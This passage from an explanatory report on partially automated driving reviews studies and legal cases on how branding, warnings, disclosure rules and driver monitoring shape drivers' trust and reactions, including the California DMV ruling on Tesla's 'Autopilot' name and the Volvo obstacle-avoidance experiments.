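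Someone who drives the first car 15,000 km a year would get about 164 warnings, or three a week, and 14 of the 164 would be real. People who learn that most alarms are false tend to stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The warnings are still worth having, because a failure is 87 times as likely as average in a kilometre with a warning. In a kilometre without one, the chance of a failure is only about 1 in 20,000.

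A warning should interrupt the driver only as much as the chance of failure justifies. A 9% chance is a good reason to have the driver look at the road, which takes a moment, but not to sound a siren. A change in a strip of lights is a suitable prompt to look. The car can save sounds and vibrations for when a failure is much more likely, and it could leave out some of the early signals if it can tell that the driver is already watching the road.

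Designers can also raise the share of warnings that are correct by limiting them to places where the car often fails. In the invented fog example, the car missed one red light in twenty. If the display worked only at traffic lights in fog, with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, 83% of its warnings would be correct.

Other drivers will do nothing until the car warns them. Even if such a driver responds in time to all 164 warnings, the display will miss 0.75 failures a year, and nobody will be watching when they happen. A driver without a display who looks away 5% of the time, at random, would miss just as many. A display that catches 95% of failures is about as good as a fairly attentive driver, and works best when added to one. A driver who waits for warnings and ignores half of them would miss nearly eight failures a year.

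### Choosing a display for each limit

The three limits in the BlueCruise lesson need three different displays. The car measures its own speed, so it can show that it has passed 65 mph and will no longer slow for a vehicle that was already stopped. This message needs no estimate of certainty and is true whenever it appears. But drivers would see it for most of a motorway trip and might soon stop noticing it, so a brief sound or light when the car passes 65 mph could help, though nobody seems to have tested this.

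When another vehicle cuts in, the best-supported way to show the system's limits is a continuous display like Seppelt and Lee's, preferably with sound. It shows the gap closing and the braking limit approaching, both of which the cruise control already measures. Designers would need to check that drivers don't watch the display instead of the traffic.

A light at the edge of the driver's vision, with a few distinct levels, is a suitable warning that lane lines are faint, followed by a sound or vibration when the driver has to steer. Kunze's results support using such a light rather than a picture on the instrument panel. But in the 2023 experiment, people who had sounds, vibrations and a visual indicator still averaged more than a metre from the centre of the lane after the markings disappeared, no better than the other participants. They had about three seconds to read the message. The camera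 may not be able to detect worn markings much earlier than that, so a map of roadworks and worn stretches would be a better source for the warning, as it could give drivers time to take the wheel before reaching them.

Spoken explanations should come before the car acts and give both the action and the reason. The evidence that this helps people drive is weaker than the evidence that they like it. In an emergency there may not be seven seconds to spare, so a takeover request needs to be short and unmistakable, with the explanation left for later.

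The designer also has to decide what to show when the system detects no problem. At Level 3, a calm display can reasonably signal that people may return to their video. A Level 2 driver must keep watching the road, but could easily mistake a green light for permission to stop. It would be safer for a Level 2 display to light the strip only when uncertainty rises, and for the lesson before the first drive to make clear that drivers must still watch the road when the strip is dark.

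## Names, advertising and legal duties to inform

Drivers encounter names, advertisements and sales talk before any lesson or display. Carmakers control much of this material, and regulators have begun to set rules for it.

### One car, two names

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020), a study for the AAA Foundation, tested how much such material matters. Ninety people who had never used a Level 2 system drove the same Cadillac for about 31 miles on a motorway in Maryland. The car had Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, but the researchers had covered the badges. Half the participants knew the system as "DriveAssist" and half as "AutonoDrive".

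Both groups received the same basic safety information, through a booklet, a video or an on-road demonstration. The DriveAssist version stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive version stressed what the system could do and how much work it saved. In the DriveAssist video, the driver rested her hands on her lap near the wheel. In the AutonoDrive video, she put them behind her head and smiled, and the narrator read the limitations quickly in a flat voice.

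| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew before driving that the system needs visible lane lines | 96% | 76% |
| Knew after driving that it does not respond to vehicles at the sides | 84% | 44% |
| Would feel more comfortable eating at the wheel | 27% | 65% |
| Would feel more comfortable using a handheld phone | 13% | 45% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it is | 11% | 42% |

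(The figures for eating and phone use come from a summary by Global Fleet Management, an industry website.)

After the briefing, 88 of the 90 participants knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over. The AutonoDrive group still overestimated the car. Before driving, this group was significantly more confident in the car than the DriveAssist group was in seven of 18 driving situations and in all eight situations that could end in a collision. The car was unlikely to prevent most of those collisions by itself.

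After half an hour of driving without trouble, the groups differed significantly on only three of the eight collision questions. The AutonoDrive group's answers had not changed significantly, but the drive had undone part of the DriveAssist group's more careful briefing. The DriveAssist group had become more confident on five of the eight questions, and the share who wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight bend had risen from 27% to 62%.

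The differences in behaviour are less worrying than the differences in belief. With a hands-free system, letting go of the wheel more often is a sign of confidence, not misuse. When the system unexpectedly handed back control near the end of its mapped area, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many drivers took more than four seconds to respond.

Singer and Jenness changed the name, the wording, the pictures and the tone of voice together, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell how much the name contributed. To find out, researchers would need four groups, pairing each name with each briefing. If "AutonoDrive" did little harm when paired with the cautious briefing, regulators would do better to focus on brochures than on names.

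Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognise it as misleading, as 42% did. But they compared whole groups, so the people who distrusted the name may have been the ones who judged the car correctly.

### What a name suggests by itself

Eric Teoh of the IIHS came closer to isolating the effect of the name in a study published in 2020. He surveyed about 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, telling them the systems' names but not their makers. For Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others, including Super Cruise, the only one of the five designed for hands-free driving at the time.

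Names probably matter less once people have used the system. In the IIHS's 2022 survey of regular users, Super Cruise users were more comfortable than Autopilot users with treating their car as self-driving, the opposite of what the names alone suggested.

AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018) reports that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. AAA blamed the names, but the figure alone cannot show that they were the cause, because some people might expect the same of a system called "lane centring".

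### California's case against Tesla

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, began investigating Tesla's advertising in May 2021. It filed two complaints on 28 July 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV accuses Tesla of falsely advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features* (2022), although the DMV's later summaries date the accusations to November 2023. The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to descriptions on Tesla's website, including one of a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

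Tesla also stated on its website that the features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The DMV argued that this disclaimer contradicted the misleading claims and did "not cure the violation".

An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed a decision that November. On 16 December, the DMV adopted the judge's findings that both terms were misleading and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge wrote that Tesla's naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

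The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and to sell cars for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the suspension of the sales licence would begin. On 17 February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing, so neither suspension would take effect (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

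In 2022 a DMV spokesperson said the department would also ask Tesla to educate drivers better about what the features could do and warn them about the limitations. The remedy the DMV announced did not include such education or warnings. Future buyers in California will not see the word "Autopilot" in Tesla's marketing, but a driver who bought a car in 2021 because of that word may still believe what it implied.

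### Tesla's defence

Tesla first argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had done nothing, which Tesla took as implicit approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Tesla also argued that the state's rules restricted "truthful and nonmisleading" speech, which the US Constitution protects.

At a hearing in June 2024, Tesla's lawyers argued that the statements could not mislead anyone because Tesla had disclosed many times that drivers must actively supervise the features. They also argued that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports. After the ruling, Tesla wrote that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem", according to KTVU's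 *Tesla faces possible sales ban in California over 'misleading' Autopilot marketing*.

The argument from warnings is the best of these, and the Maryland experiment partly supports it. Nearly all participants understood that they had to supervise, whatever the system was called, and the name itself now includes the word "Supervised". But participants who knew they had to supervise still overestimated the car, and a warning to supervise does not identify the hazards the car will miss.

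The other two arguments are weaker. If "capability" describes a future car, a buyer learns nothing from it about the one in the showroom. A lack of complaints is also poor evidence that nobody misunderstood, because people who trust a car too much don't know they have anything to complain about. A survey of what owners believed would have been more useful to both sides.

### The position in late 2026

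Tesla asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to cancel the DMV's order in a complaint dated 13 February 2026, four days before the DMV announced that Tesla had complied. Tesla argues that the order "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser, according to *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026). No ruling in that lawsuit seems to have been reported by early December.

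In a separate case, buyers in California sued Tesla over a claim on its website that cars sold since October 2016 contained the hardware needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not, for now, sue as a group. The judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before buying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the lawsuit continues.

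Anyone who wants to correct overtrust faces the same difficulty. Two owners of identical cars may have seen different advertisements, or none, so a maker cannot assume they start with the same false beliefs and has to ask them what they believe.

Tesla changed its system's name in Europe to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in early October 2026 but kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American website. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) connects the change to Tesla's efforts to win approval across the continent. The Dutch authority had stressed in April that a car with the system "is not self-driving".

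EU countries may vote on the system on 15 December, according to the *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation. *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that France intends to vote in favour.

Comparing what American and European drivers believe would not isolate the effect of the two names, because the version that the Dutch approved is also more restrictive than the American one. The restrictions could themselves explain a difference in beliefs.

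### What the rules require makers to tell drivers

Two United Nations regulations, which many countries apply when approving cars, cover different levels of automation. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3 and deals mainly with dynamic knowledge. The car must show whether the system is on and whether it has failed, and must request a takeover with a visual signal plus a sound or vibration. If the driver does not respond, the car must stop itself, but generally no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

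UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance systems. It requires manufacturers to provide free information, beyond the owner's manual, about the driver's responsibility and the system's capabilities and limits. This information must be in language that non-technical people can understand. The regulation also prohibits manufacturers from describing the system in a way that misleads customers about what it can do.

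This is close to a legal duty of informed safety, but it only requires that the information be available. A video or a web page is enough, although few car buyers look online for such information. A maker can therefore fulfil the duty without drivers learning anything, even though their trust depends on what they take in.

A UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026. The draft relies on a safety case, in which the maker argues from evidence that its system is safe. If a system needs a person to take over, a convincing safety case should also include evidence that ordinary users know when and how to do so.

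Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two marketing offences. Ministers can reserve words or symbols for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving, and a business commits the first offence if it uses them to promote other vehicles to the public. The second offence covers marketing likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely without a person monitoring it.

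The first offence has no effect until ministers list the reserved terms. In 2025 the government consulted on a proposed list that included "self-driving" and "driverless", and it planned to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027. Both offences protect the distinction between driver assistance and self-driving. They would not oblige Ford to mention a 65 mph threshold, because an advertisement can honestly describe BlueCruise as driver assistance and leave the threshold out.

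China tightened its rules after a Xiaomi car crashed in March 2025, killing three students. The car's driver assistance had been steering shortly before the crash. The following month, the industry ministry told carmakers to define the functional boundaries of their driver assistance, avoid exaggerated or false advertising, and fulfil their duty to inform users. This comes closer to informed safety than the British offences do, because it not only bans exaggeration but also requires makers to work out the limits and tell people about them. As in Europe, how much this helps drivers depends on how makers carry it out.

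### Rating what makers tell buyers

Euro NCAP, the European programme best known for its crash-test star ratings, has tried to reward honest information. In 2020 it introduced separate grades for assisted driving, based on how much the car helped and how well the maker kept the driver engaged. The engagement score covered consumer information, including the system's name and marketing, as well as driver monitoring and the car's displays.

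Euro NCAP gave credit for assistance only up to the engagement score, so good assistance could not make up for poor engagement. The Tesla Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance and 36 for engagement, so it received 36 for the two together. Its overall grade was "Moderate", the second lowest of four, despite an excellent score for safety backup, which covers what the car does in an emergency.

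That rule suits informed safety well, since drivers have more reason to stop watching the road in a more capable Level 2 car. But the engagement score combined several things, so a buyer could not tell from a poor result whether the name or the driver monitoring was to blame. The assessors also judged the maker's material themselves, though they could have shown it to a sample of buyers and asked what they thought the car would do.

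### How people understand "careful and competent"

Official descriptions of safety can also mislead people. The Automated Vehicles Act requires authorised self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops in which 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk discussed what this standard means.

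Participants disagreed about what "careful and competent" means. One thought that half of all drivers met the standard, while another wanted automated vehicles to be better than the top 5% of drivers. "There are 15 different opinions about what it means," one driver complained. Most participants who drove thought that the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so.

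People accepted the standard only once the organisers had made clear, with a graph, that it is well above average driving. A car buyer would probably never hear that explanation. The workshops were too small and selective to show what most of the public thinks, but they do show that the phrase needs explaining.

When participants considered particular road incidents, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. Someone who understands "careful and competent" this way may expect a self-driving car almost never to crash, and will trust it more than the legal standard justifies. People may also refuse to use a car that drives more safely than they do if they take the phrase to mean "average".

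Even if people understood the benchmark perfectly, it would describe only the car's overall safety. Participants tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed for the conditions. The researchers recommend building the benchmark on such behaviours and showing them to the public on video. This would be more useful to a driver than a single standard, provided that the videos also show what the car does badly.

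The participants distrusted information that came directly from manufacturers and trusted independent certification more. UN Regulation 171 makes the manufacturer responsible for informing the driver, so drivers may distrust the information they are given. An independent body could check the manufacturer's list of limits or publish its own.

### Whether a tap on "I agree" informs anyone

A maker can meet some of these duties by showing a warning on the car's screen and asking the driver to accept it. Such a warning reaches people who borrow the car or buy it second-hand, and it can appear every time they set off. It also leaves a record that may help the maker after a crash, which critics suspect is its main purpose.

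*Legal issues in automated vehicles* (Pattinson, Chen and Basu, 2020) examines what the record would be worth under English common law. The paper considers a car that drives itself for part of the journey and then hands control back. Taking over is risky because drivers in studies the paper cites needed between 8 and 40 seconds to regain their awareness of the road. Suppose the screen explains this risk, the driver taps "I agree", and the car then crashes during a handover.

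The maker might then rely on the defence of *volenti non fit injuria*, under which a person who willingly accepts a known risk cannot claim for the resulting harm. But the defence works only if the driver understood the nature and extent of the risk. Pattinson and colleagues doubt that a tap on a screen can establish that understanding. People routinely accept online terms without reading them, and airline passengers pay little attention to safety demonstrations. A driver already in the seat wants to set off, and designers try to make that as easy as possible.

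They conclude that a court might treat the consent as invalid, which would leave makers and insurers unsure who pays. The driver would have agreed without being informed, and the maker's record of that agreement would not protect the company. As a partial remedy, they propose driver training, perhaps with a special licence, so that the driver already understands the risk when the screen appears.

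The argument is theoretical, as they acknowledge. They had no direct evidence of how drivers respond to such screens, and drivers might pay more attention to a warning in a car than to a website's terms, especially if the warning mentions a fine or a criminal charge. They also leave out defective cars, for which a maker cannot escape liability this way.

British consumer law gives another reason for doubt. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot use a contract term or notice to exclude its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Agreeing to such a term does not by itself mean that a customer has accepted the risk. A driver's consent cannot bind anyone outside the car, such as the people killed in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

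With Level 2 driver assistance, the driver is responsible for supervising from the start, so an on-screen warning has a smaller legal role. It can remind drivers to supervise. Makers may still cite it later to argue that nobody could have misunderstood, as Tesla cited its disclosures in California. The Maryland drivers knew their job but misjudged the car, which is evidence against this use of warnings too.

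A maker can check whether a warning has informed drivers by replacing the tap with a question about one of the car's limits, like those in the BlueCruise lesson. A driver who answers correctly is better informed, but has also given the maker a stronger argument that they knowingly accepted the risk. Some drivers might reasonably avoid a lesson if the results could count against them in court. The law can reduce this conflict by deciding who is responsible regardless of what the driver agreed to. Britain's 2024 Act partly does this. When an authorised vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, whatever they tapped on the screen beforehand.

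## When drivers know the limits and still do not act

A driver who has learned that the car may not stop for an obstacle still has to brake or steer when one appears. In the Warwick study, accidents fell after the briefing, but many informed participants still crashed. The AAA Foundation's lessons raised drivers' knowledge without clearly improving their decisions. Researchers at Volvo Cars studied this gap between knowing and acting more closely by filming drivers who did not avoid an obstacle in plain view.

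### An obstacle after half an hour

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing automation. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes while it followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. There was no other traffic, and two researchers rode along, one as a safety driver. The Volvo steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. Then the car in front swerved, revealing an inflatable dummy car or a full garbage bag about three seconds ahead. Drivers could also have glimpsed the obstacle several seconds earlier, from a bend.

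In the first experiment, the Volvo braked for the obstacle by itself. The 30 drivers had heard that the car could drive the whole route but that they should supervise it. More than a third of them took their eyes off the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one stared at the middle of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver started steering before the car braked.

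In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning, so the remaining 76 drivers had to act. Sixteen of them had read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their own responsibility. The other 60 had taken a half-hour lesson, most of them between a day and two weeks earlier. They were told that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer around them. All 76 got a reminder if they looked away for too long, and half of the 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

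| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on road | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Lesson | Eyes on road | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Lesson | Eyes on road | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Lesson | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Lesson | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Car | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. The differences between the groups are small enough to be chance. With 76 drivers, the result is compatible with a true overall rate anywhere from 19% to 39%.

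### Expectation mismatch

Victor and colleagues call the problem an expectation mismatch. The driver expects the car to deal with the obstacle and realises too late that it won't. The researchers compare this to two players who each leave a ball to the other. Reminders to watch the road don't help, because the driver is already watching but has misjudged whose job it is to act.

After the event, drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle it, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.2 among those who crashed and 3.8 among those who did not. Some who crashed explained that the car had driven well until then. One expected it to brake for the obstacle because it had "braked towards the lead car all the time". That was a sensible inference from half an hour of driving, but it was wrong because, as in San Antonio, a car that slows for moving traffic may still not respond to something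 stationary.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used videos of the same 76 drivers to determine when each one reacted. They classed 46 drivers as high in trust and 26 as low, with four in between. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group. Both groups first looked surprised about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the typical high-trust driver began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the typical low-trust driver, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Some of those who crashed never touched the wheel, and none braked.

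Having to hold the wheel made no detectable difference. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who had taken the same lesson without it, and they did not start steering any earlier. Drivers who are waiting for the car to swerve have no steering reflex to rely on, but Pipkorn and colleagues note that holding the wheel may help more in other emergencies, such as when the car suddenly steers the wrong way and the driver corrects it by reflex.

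### What the Volvo experiments leave open

Drivers rated their trust after the event, and a driver who has just hit a bag without reacting has an obvious reason to say they trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association rather than proof of a cause. High trust was also not enough to cause a crash, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle.

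Inattention also played a larger part than the phrase "eyes on threat" in the paper's title suggests. Nearly everyone was looking ahead in the last two seconds. But among the 60 drivers who took the lesson, 38% of those who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a separate analysis, which found that most of the drivers who crashed had also watched the road less during the preceding half-hour.

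A few drivers may not have taken the danger seriously. Some who hit the bag in the second experiment said that this was a controlled test and a collision would probably have been harmless, and two said they had decided not to intervene. Fewer people would expect hitting an object on a public road to be harmless.

The most important gap for informed safety is that no uninformed group had to avoid the obstacle. The only drivers with minimal instructions had a car that braked for them. Some instructed drivers still crashed, but the experiments cannot show whether instruction prevented other crashes. The closest comparison is among drivers who encountered the bag with only the eye reminder, where 31% of those who had read the manual crashed and 27% of those who had taken the lesson did, which is no real difference. No group drove by hand either, so nobody knows how many people in an ordinary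 car would have hit an obstacle that appeared three seconds ahead.

The drivers who crashed may not have known the limit. The researchers gave drivers the information but report no test of whether drivers understood or remembered it. One driver who had read the manual said afterwards that they "did not know that I should act on my own", which is what the manual was supposed to teach.

### When the description does not match the car

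In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, a study for NHTSA, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) varied what they told drivers about a car separately from what it could do. They modified the steering of an Infiniti Q50 at Virginia Tech. One version stayed in the centre of its lane and handled most bends, while the other wandered from side to side and needed help to get round bends.

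Half of the 96 participants were told that they would "likely need to intervene", and the other half that they might have to in rare circumstances. Half of each group then drove the better version and half drove the worse one, so the description was wrong for 48 people. Participants drove 36 miles on public roads before moving to a test track.

On public roads, people who had heard the optimistic description were more likely to have their hands off the wheel, whichever version they were driving. Their odds were 3.1 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 9.3). Russell and colleagues describe a similar result on the test track as "three times as likely", which overstates it. If 30% of those who heard the cautious description had their hands off, an odds ratio of 3.1 would imply 57% of the other group, slightly less than twice the share.

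The car's actual ability had no detectable effect on whether people held the wheel, even though one version wandered in its lane. On the track, the description also affected where people looked, but only in the better car. Drivers there who had been led to expect good steering looked away from the road for about one second more in every 15 than those who expected poor steering.

Each participant made 12 runs along the track and faced one of two surprises on the seventh. In one, a safety driver in the back seat steered the car over the lane marking, using a hidden second steering wheel. In the other, the car ahead pulled aside to reveal another that had braked from 40 mph to 20. Neither the description nor the car's capability changed how long drivers took to resolve the situation. In 13 cases, the driver had not reacted when the researchers stepped in after six seconds.

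This null result is weaker evidence against informing drivers than it looks. The two descriptions differed only on steering, so drivers had no reason to react differently to a slow car ahead. The cruise control could also slow down for that car by itself, and the researchers counted the event as resolved once it had. Several drivers were watching and chose to wait to "see what the car would do". Waiting did no harm here because the car could handle the event, but it would have been dangerous on the Volvo track.

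Drivers behaved more cautiously after the surprise, even though the researchers had told them there would be no more. The odds that their hands were off the wheel halved, and while a video was playing they looked away from the road for 8 percentage points less of the time. But their trust ratings did not fall significantly, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the change.

### From a fact to an action

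Drivers in these studies may have failed to act for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

One possible reason drivers do not act on a limit they know is that they may not use it to predict what the car will do in the moment. A driver learns in a classroom that the car does not detect objects on the road. Half an hour later on the track, the driver has a fresher impression that the car has dealt with everything so far. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust built up by driving can override what people learned beforehand. The uneventful half-hour gave no evidence about how the car would handle an obstacle, but drivers seem not to have distinguished between trusting it in uneventful driving and trusting it to avoid obstacles.

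Pipkorn and colleagues propose a more detailed mechanism. An obstacle grows in the driver's field of view as the car approaches, and someone driving by hand brakes when it grows faster than expected. A driver who expects the car to brake tolerates more growth before becoming alarmed. That would explain why the high-trust drivers noticed the obstacle as early as the others but steered later. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

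Another reason is declining vigilance. People get worse at watching for rare events the longer they do it. In an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, people pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard during a 40-minute simulated drive. Their overall performance was similar with and without Level 2 automation, but it deteriorated more with the automation, and they became worse at telling hazards from harmless events. A briefing on the car's limits does not stop this decline, though it can warn drivers to expect it. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness* (Biondi, Horrey and Donmez, 2023) describes a road study with a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac, in which vigilance also declined more in Level 2 mode than in manual driving, though the amount varied between the cars.

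The third reason is that waiting to see whether the car will act leaves the driver little time to respond if it doesn't. The automation in the first Volvo experiment began to brake two seconds before the obstacle. If a driver waits for this braking and takes one second to respond when it doesn't come, they start to steer 19 metres from the obstacle, which is close to what the typical high-trust driver did.

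A recent experiment at the University of Leeds helps separate these explanations. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people drive on simulated urban roads at 30 mph. Everyone drove both by hand and with a hands-off Level 2 system, by day and after dark. The researchers told them that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard, so they had no reason to wait for it to act. About once a minute, a pedestrian or an oncoming car created a real or potential hazard.

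Drivers generally looked at the hazards just as early with the automation as without it, but they braked or steered 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later when a pedestrian stepped into the road or a car turned across their path. At 30 mph, a car covers 9 to 14 metres in that time. Drivers using the automation were also less likely to react to pedestrians who walked up to the road and stopped, while drivers in manual mode often slowed down or moved over for them.

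Expectation mismatch can hardly explain this delay, because the drivers knew that the car would do nothing and practised on one event after another. Nor can a long decline in vigilance, since each drive took only about nine minutes. Lee and colleagues point to the break between seeing and steering when hands and feet are off the controls. Cost may also matter. An ordinary driver can brake lightly for a pedestrian who might step out, whereas braking in the simulator switched the automation off and the driver then had to re-engage it. (The comparison may exaggerate the difference a little. Any steering movement of more than two degrees counted as a reaction, and people driving by hand make small corrections anyway.)

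So even alert drivers who correctly understand the automation's limits may still respond up to a second late. Having their hands off the wheel probably contributes to this delay. Lee and colleagues cite another recent study in which drivers responded faster to unannounced failures when their hands were on the wheel. The Volvo result suggests that this benefit disappears if the driver expects the car to act.

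### Monitoring the driver

If knowledge fades and vigilance declines, the car can check whether the driver is watching. Supporters of driver monitoring argue that good automation foreseeably makes drivers inattentive, and that the maker should guard against this rather than rely on drivers' self-discipline. The San Antonio crash fits their argument, because the driver was barely looking at the road. So does the IIHS finding that drivers became more disengaged over a month of using lane centring.

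The Volvo experiments provide good evidence that reminders keep drivers' eyes on the road. Without reminders, 11 of 30 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds at least once. Nobody did in the second experiment, which had reminders. In the third experiment, the system also switched itself off if drivers looked away for 15 seconds, which is a form of lockout.

In the same experiments, more than a quarter of the drivers crashed despite the monitoring. A researcher in the back seat watched each driver's face on video and triggered the reminders by hand, so the monitoring did not depend on a car's ability to recognise where someone is looking. Even when a camera shows that a driver is looking at a garbage bag, it does not show whether the driver expects the car to steer around it.

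Real driver-monitoring systems are less accurate than an attentive researcher. Biondi and colleagues summarise a 2022 AAA test of four systems, two that used driver-facing cameras and two that used steering input. None detected every case of distraction, but the camera systems did better. They also describe a study in which four experimental algorithms correctly identified the driver's state only about half the time when the driver was not distracted. One algorithm's accuracy fell to 30% when distraction was high. Small eye movements are much more common than head turns and harder to detect.

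Warnings and lockouts can teach people to satisfy the sensor. One Tesla driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to prove that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. Another said that when they forget to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, the car beeps and "it'll kick you out". A lockout gives that driver a reason to pay attention next time, but it immediately hands the whole driving task to someone the system has just flagged as inattentive, so it needs to come with plenty of warning.

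### Automation as a backup

Other researchers propose reversing the roles, so that the person drives and the automation takes over when the person is distracted. The driver then always has something to do and does not have to supervise. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, with 91 students who used a desktop simulator while doing a memory task on a laptop. Some supervised an automated car, some drove with automated backup, and some drove with no automation. A fallen tree and a stalled motorcycle appeared on the road, and the automated car was programmed to drive straight into them.

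Students who supervised the automation looked away more than those who drove, and they failed to respond to the obstacles more often. Keeping a hand on the wheel helped supervisors respond. The backup kept the car on the road better than students did without it. One version of the backup took over whenever the driver looked away for too long, and people disliked it. Another took over only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. It intervened less and was no less safe, and people were about as satisfied with it as with automated driving.

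Half of the students with a backup system did not know they had one. Cabrall and colleagues hid it because they reasoned that people can't rely on a system they don't know about, and they found no appreciable harm. Hiding the backup is the opposite of informed safety, and it would be hard to keep up outside a laboratory because owners would eventually notice the car steering by itself and tell each other. A more practical version would tell owners that the backup exists and what it may miss, but not show when it is active.

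The evidence for backup automation is still thin. Each drive lasted less than three minutes, and a technical fault made the system slower than planned to classify drivers as distracted. *Adaptive automation*, another simulator study, used easy drives of about six minutes with no obstacles or traffic, and its eye tracker sometimes lost sight of the driver's eyes. Nobody can tell from such short drives whether people would rely on the backup after a few months, as they do with other automation. A backup also does not relieve drivers of steering on a long motorway trip, which many buyers want a system to do.

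Less precise lane keeping might be a cheaper way to keep drivers involved. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that it would make people steer more and trust the car less. The Virginia experiment gives little support for this, as people held the wheel no more often in the car that wandered.

### Designs that do not depend on the driver

In the view of Victor and colleagues, either drivers must understand beyond doubt that they are in charge of an assistance system, or the automation must not rely on them at all. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, an on-road study of people using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S, supports their doubts about anything in between. It found evidence of complacency, overtrust and confusion about which mode the car was in.

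A clear request to take over can remove confusion about whose job it is to act. In her doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) reports that nobody crashed when an automated car issued such a request before the same kind of obstacle. Unlike the drivers supervising the Volvo, these drivers had been free to stop watching the road, but they knew they were driving by the time they reached the obstacle. For up to 15 seconds after the request, they still watched the road less than in manual driving, so the request has to come early.

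This is strong evidence for a good Level 3 system but of little use for Level 2. A car can alert the driver only if it detects that it is approaching something it cannot handle, and the Volvo drivers crashed because their cars gave no warning. Pipkorn concludes that engineers should design assisted and automated driving separately, because what is unsafe in one may be safe in the other.

A car that drives without any supervision would also have to meet a demanding standard. According to Swedish figures from 2017 that Victor and colleagues cite, cars on motorways there had one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 126 million km. An automated fleet would have to cover about 380 million km without such a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. Makers can fix individual weaknesses much sooner, for example by limiting the system to speeds at which it can stop for a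 stationary car. Until they do, drivers have to supervise the cars already on the road.

### The reply for informed safety

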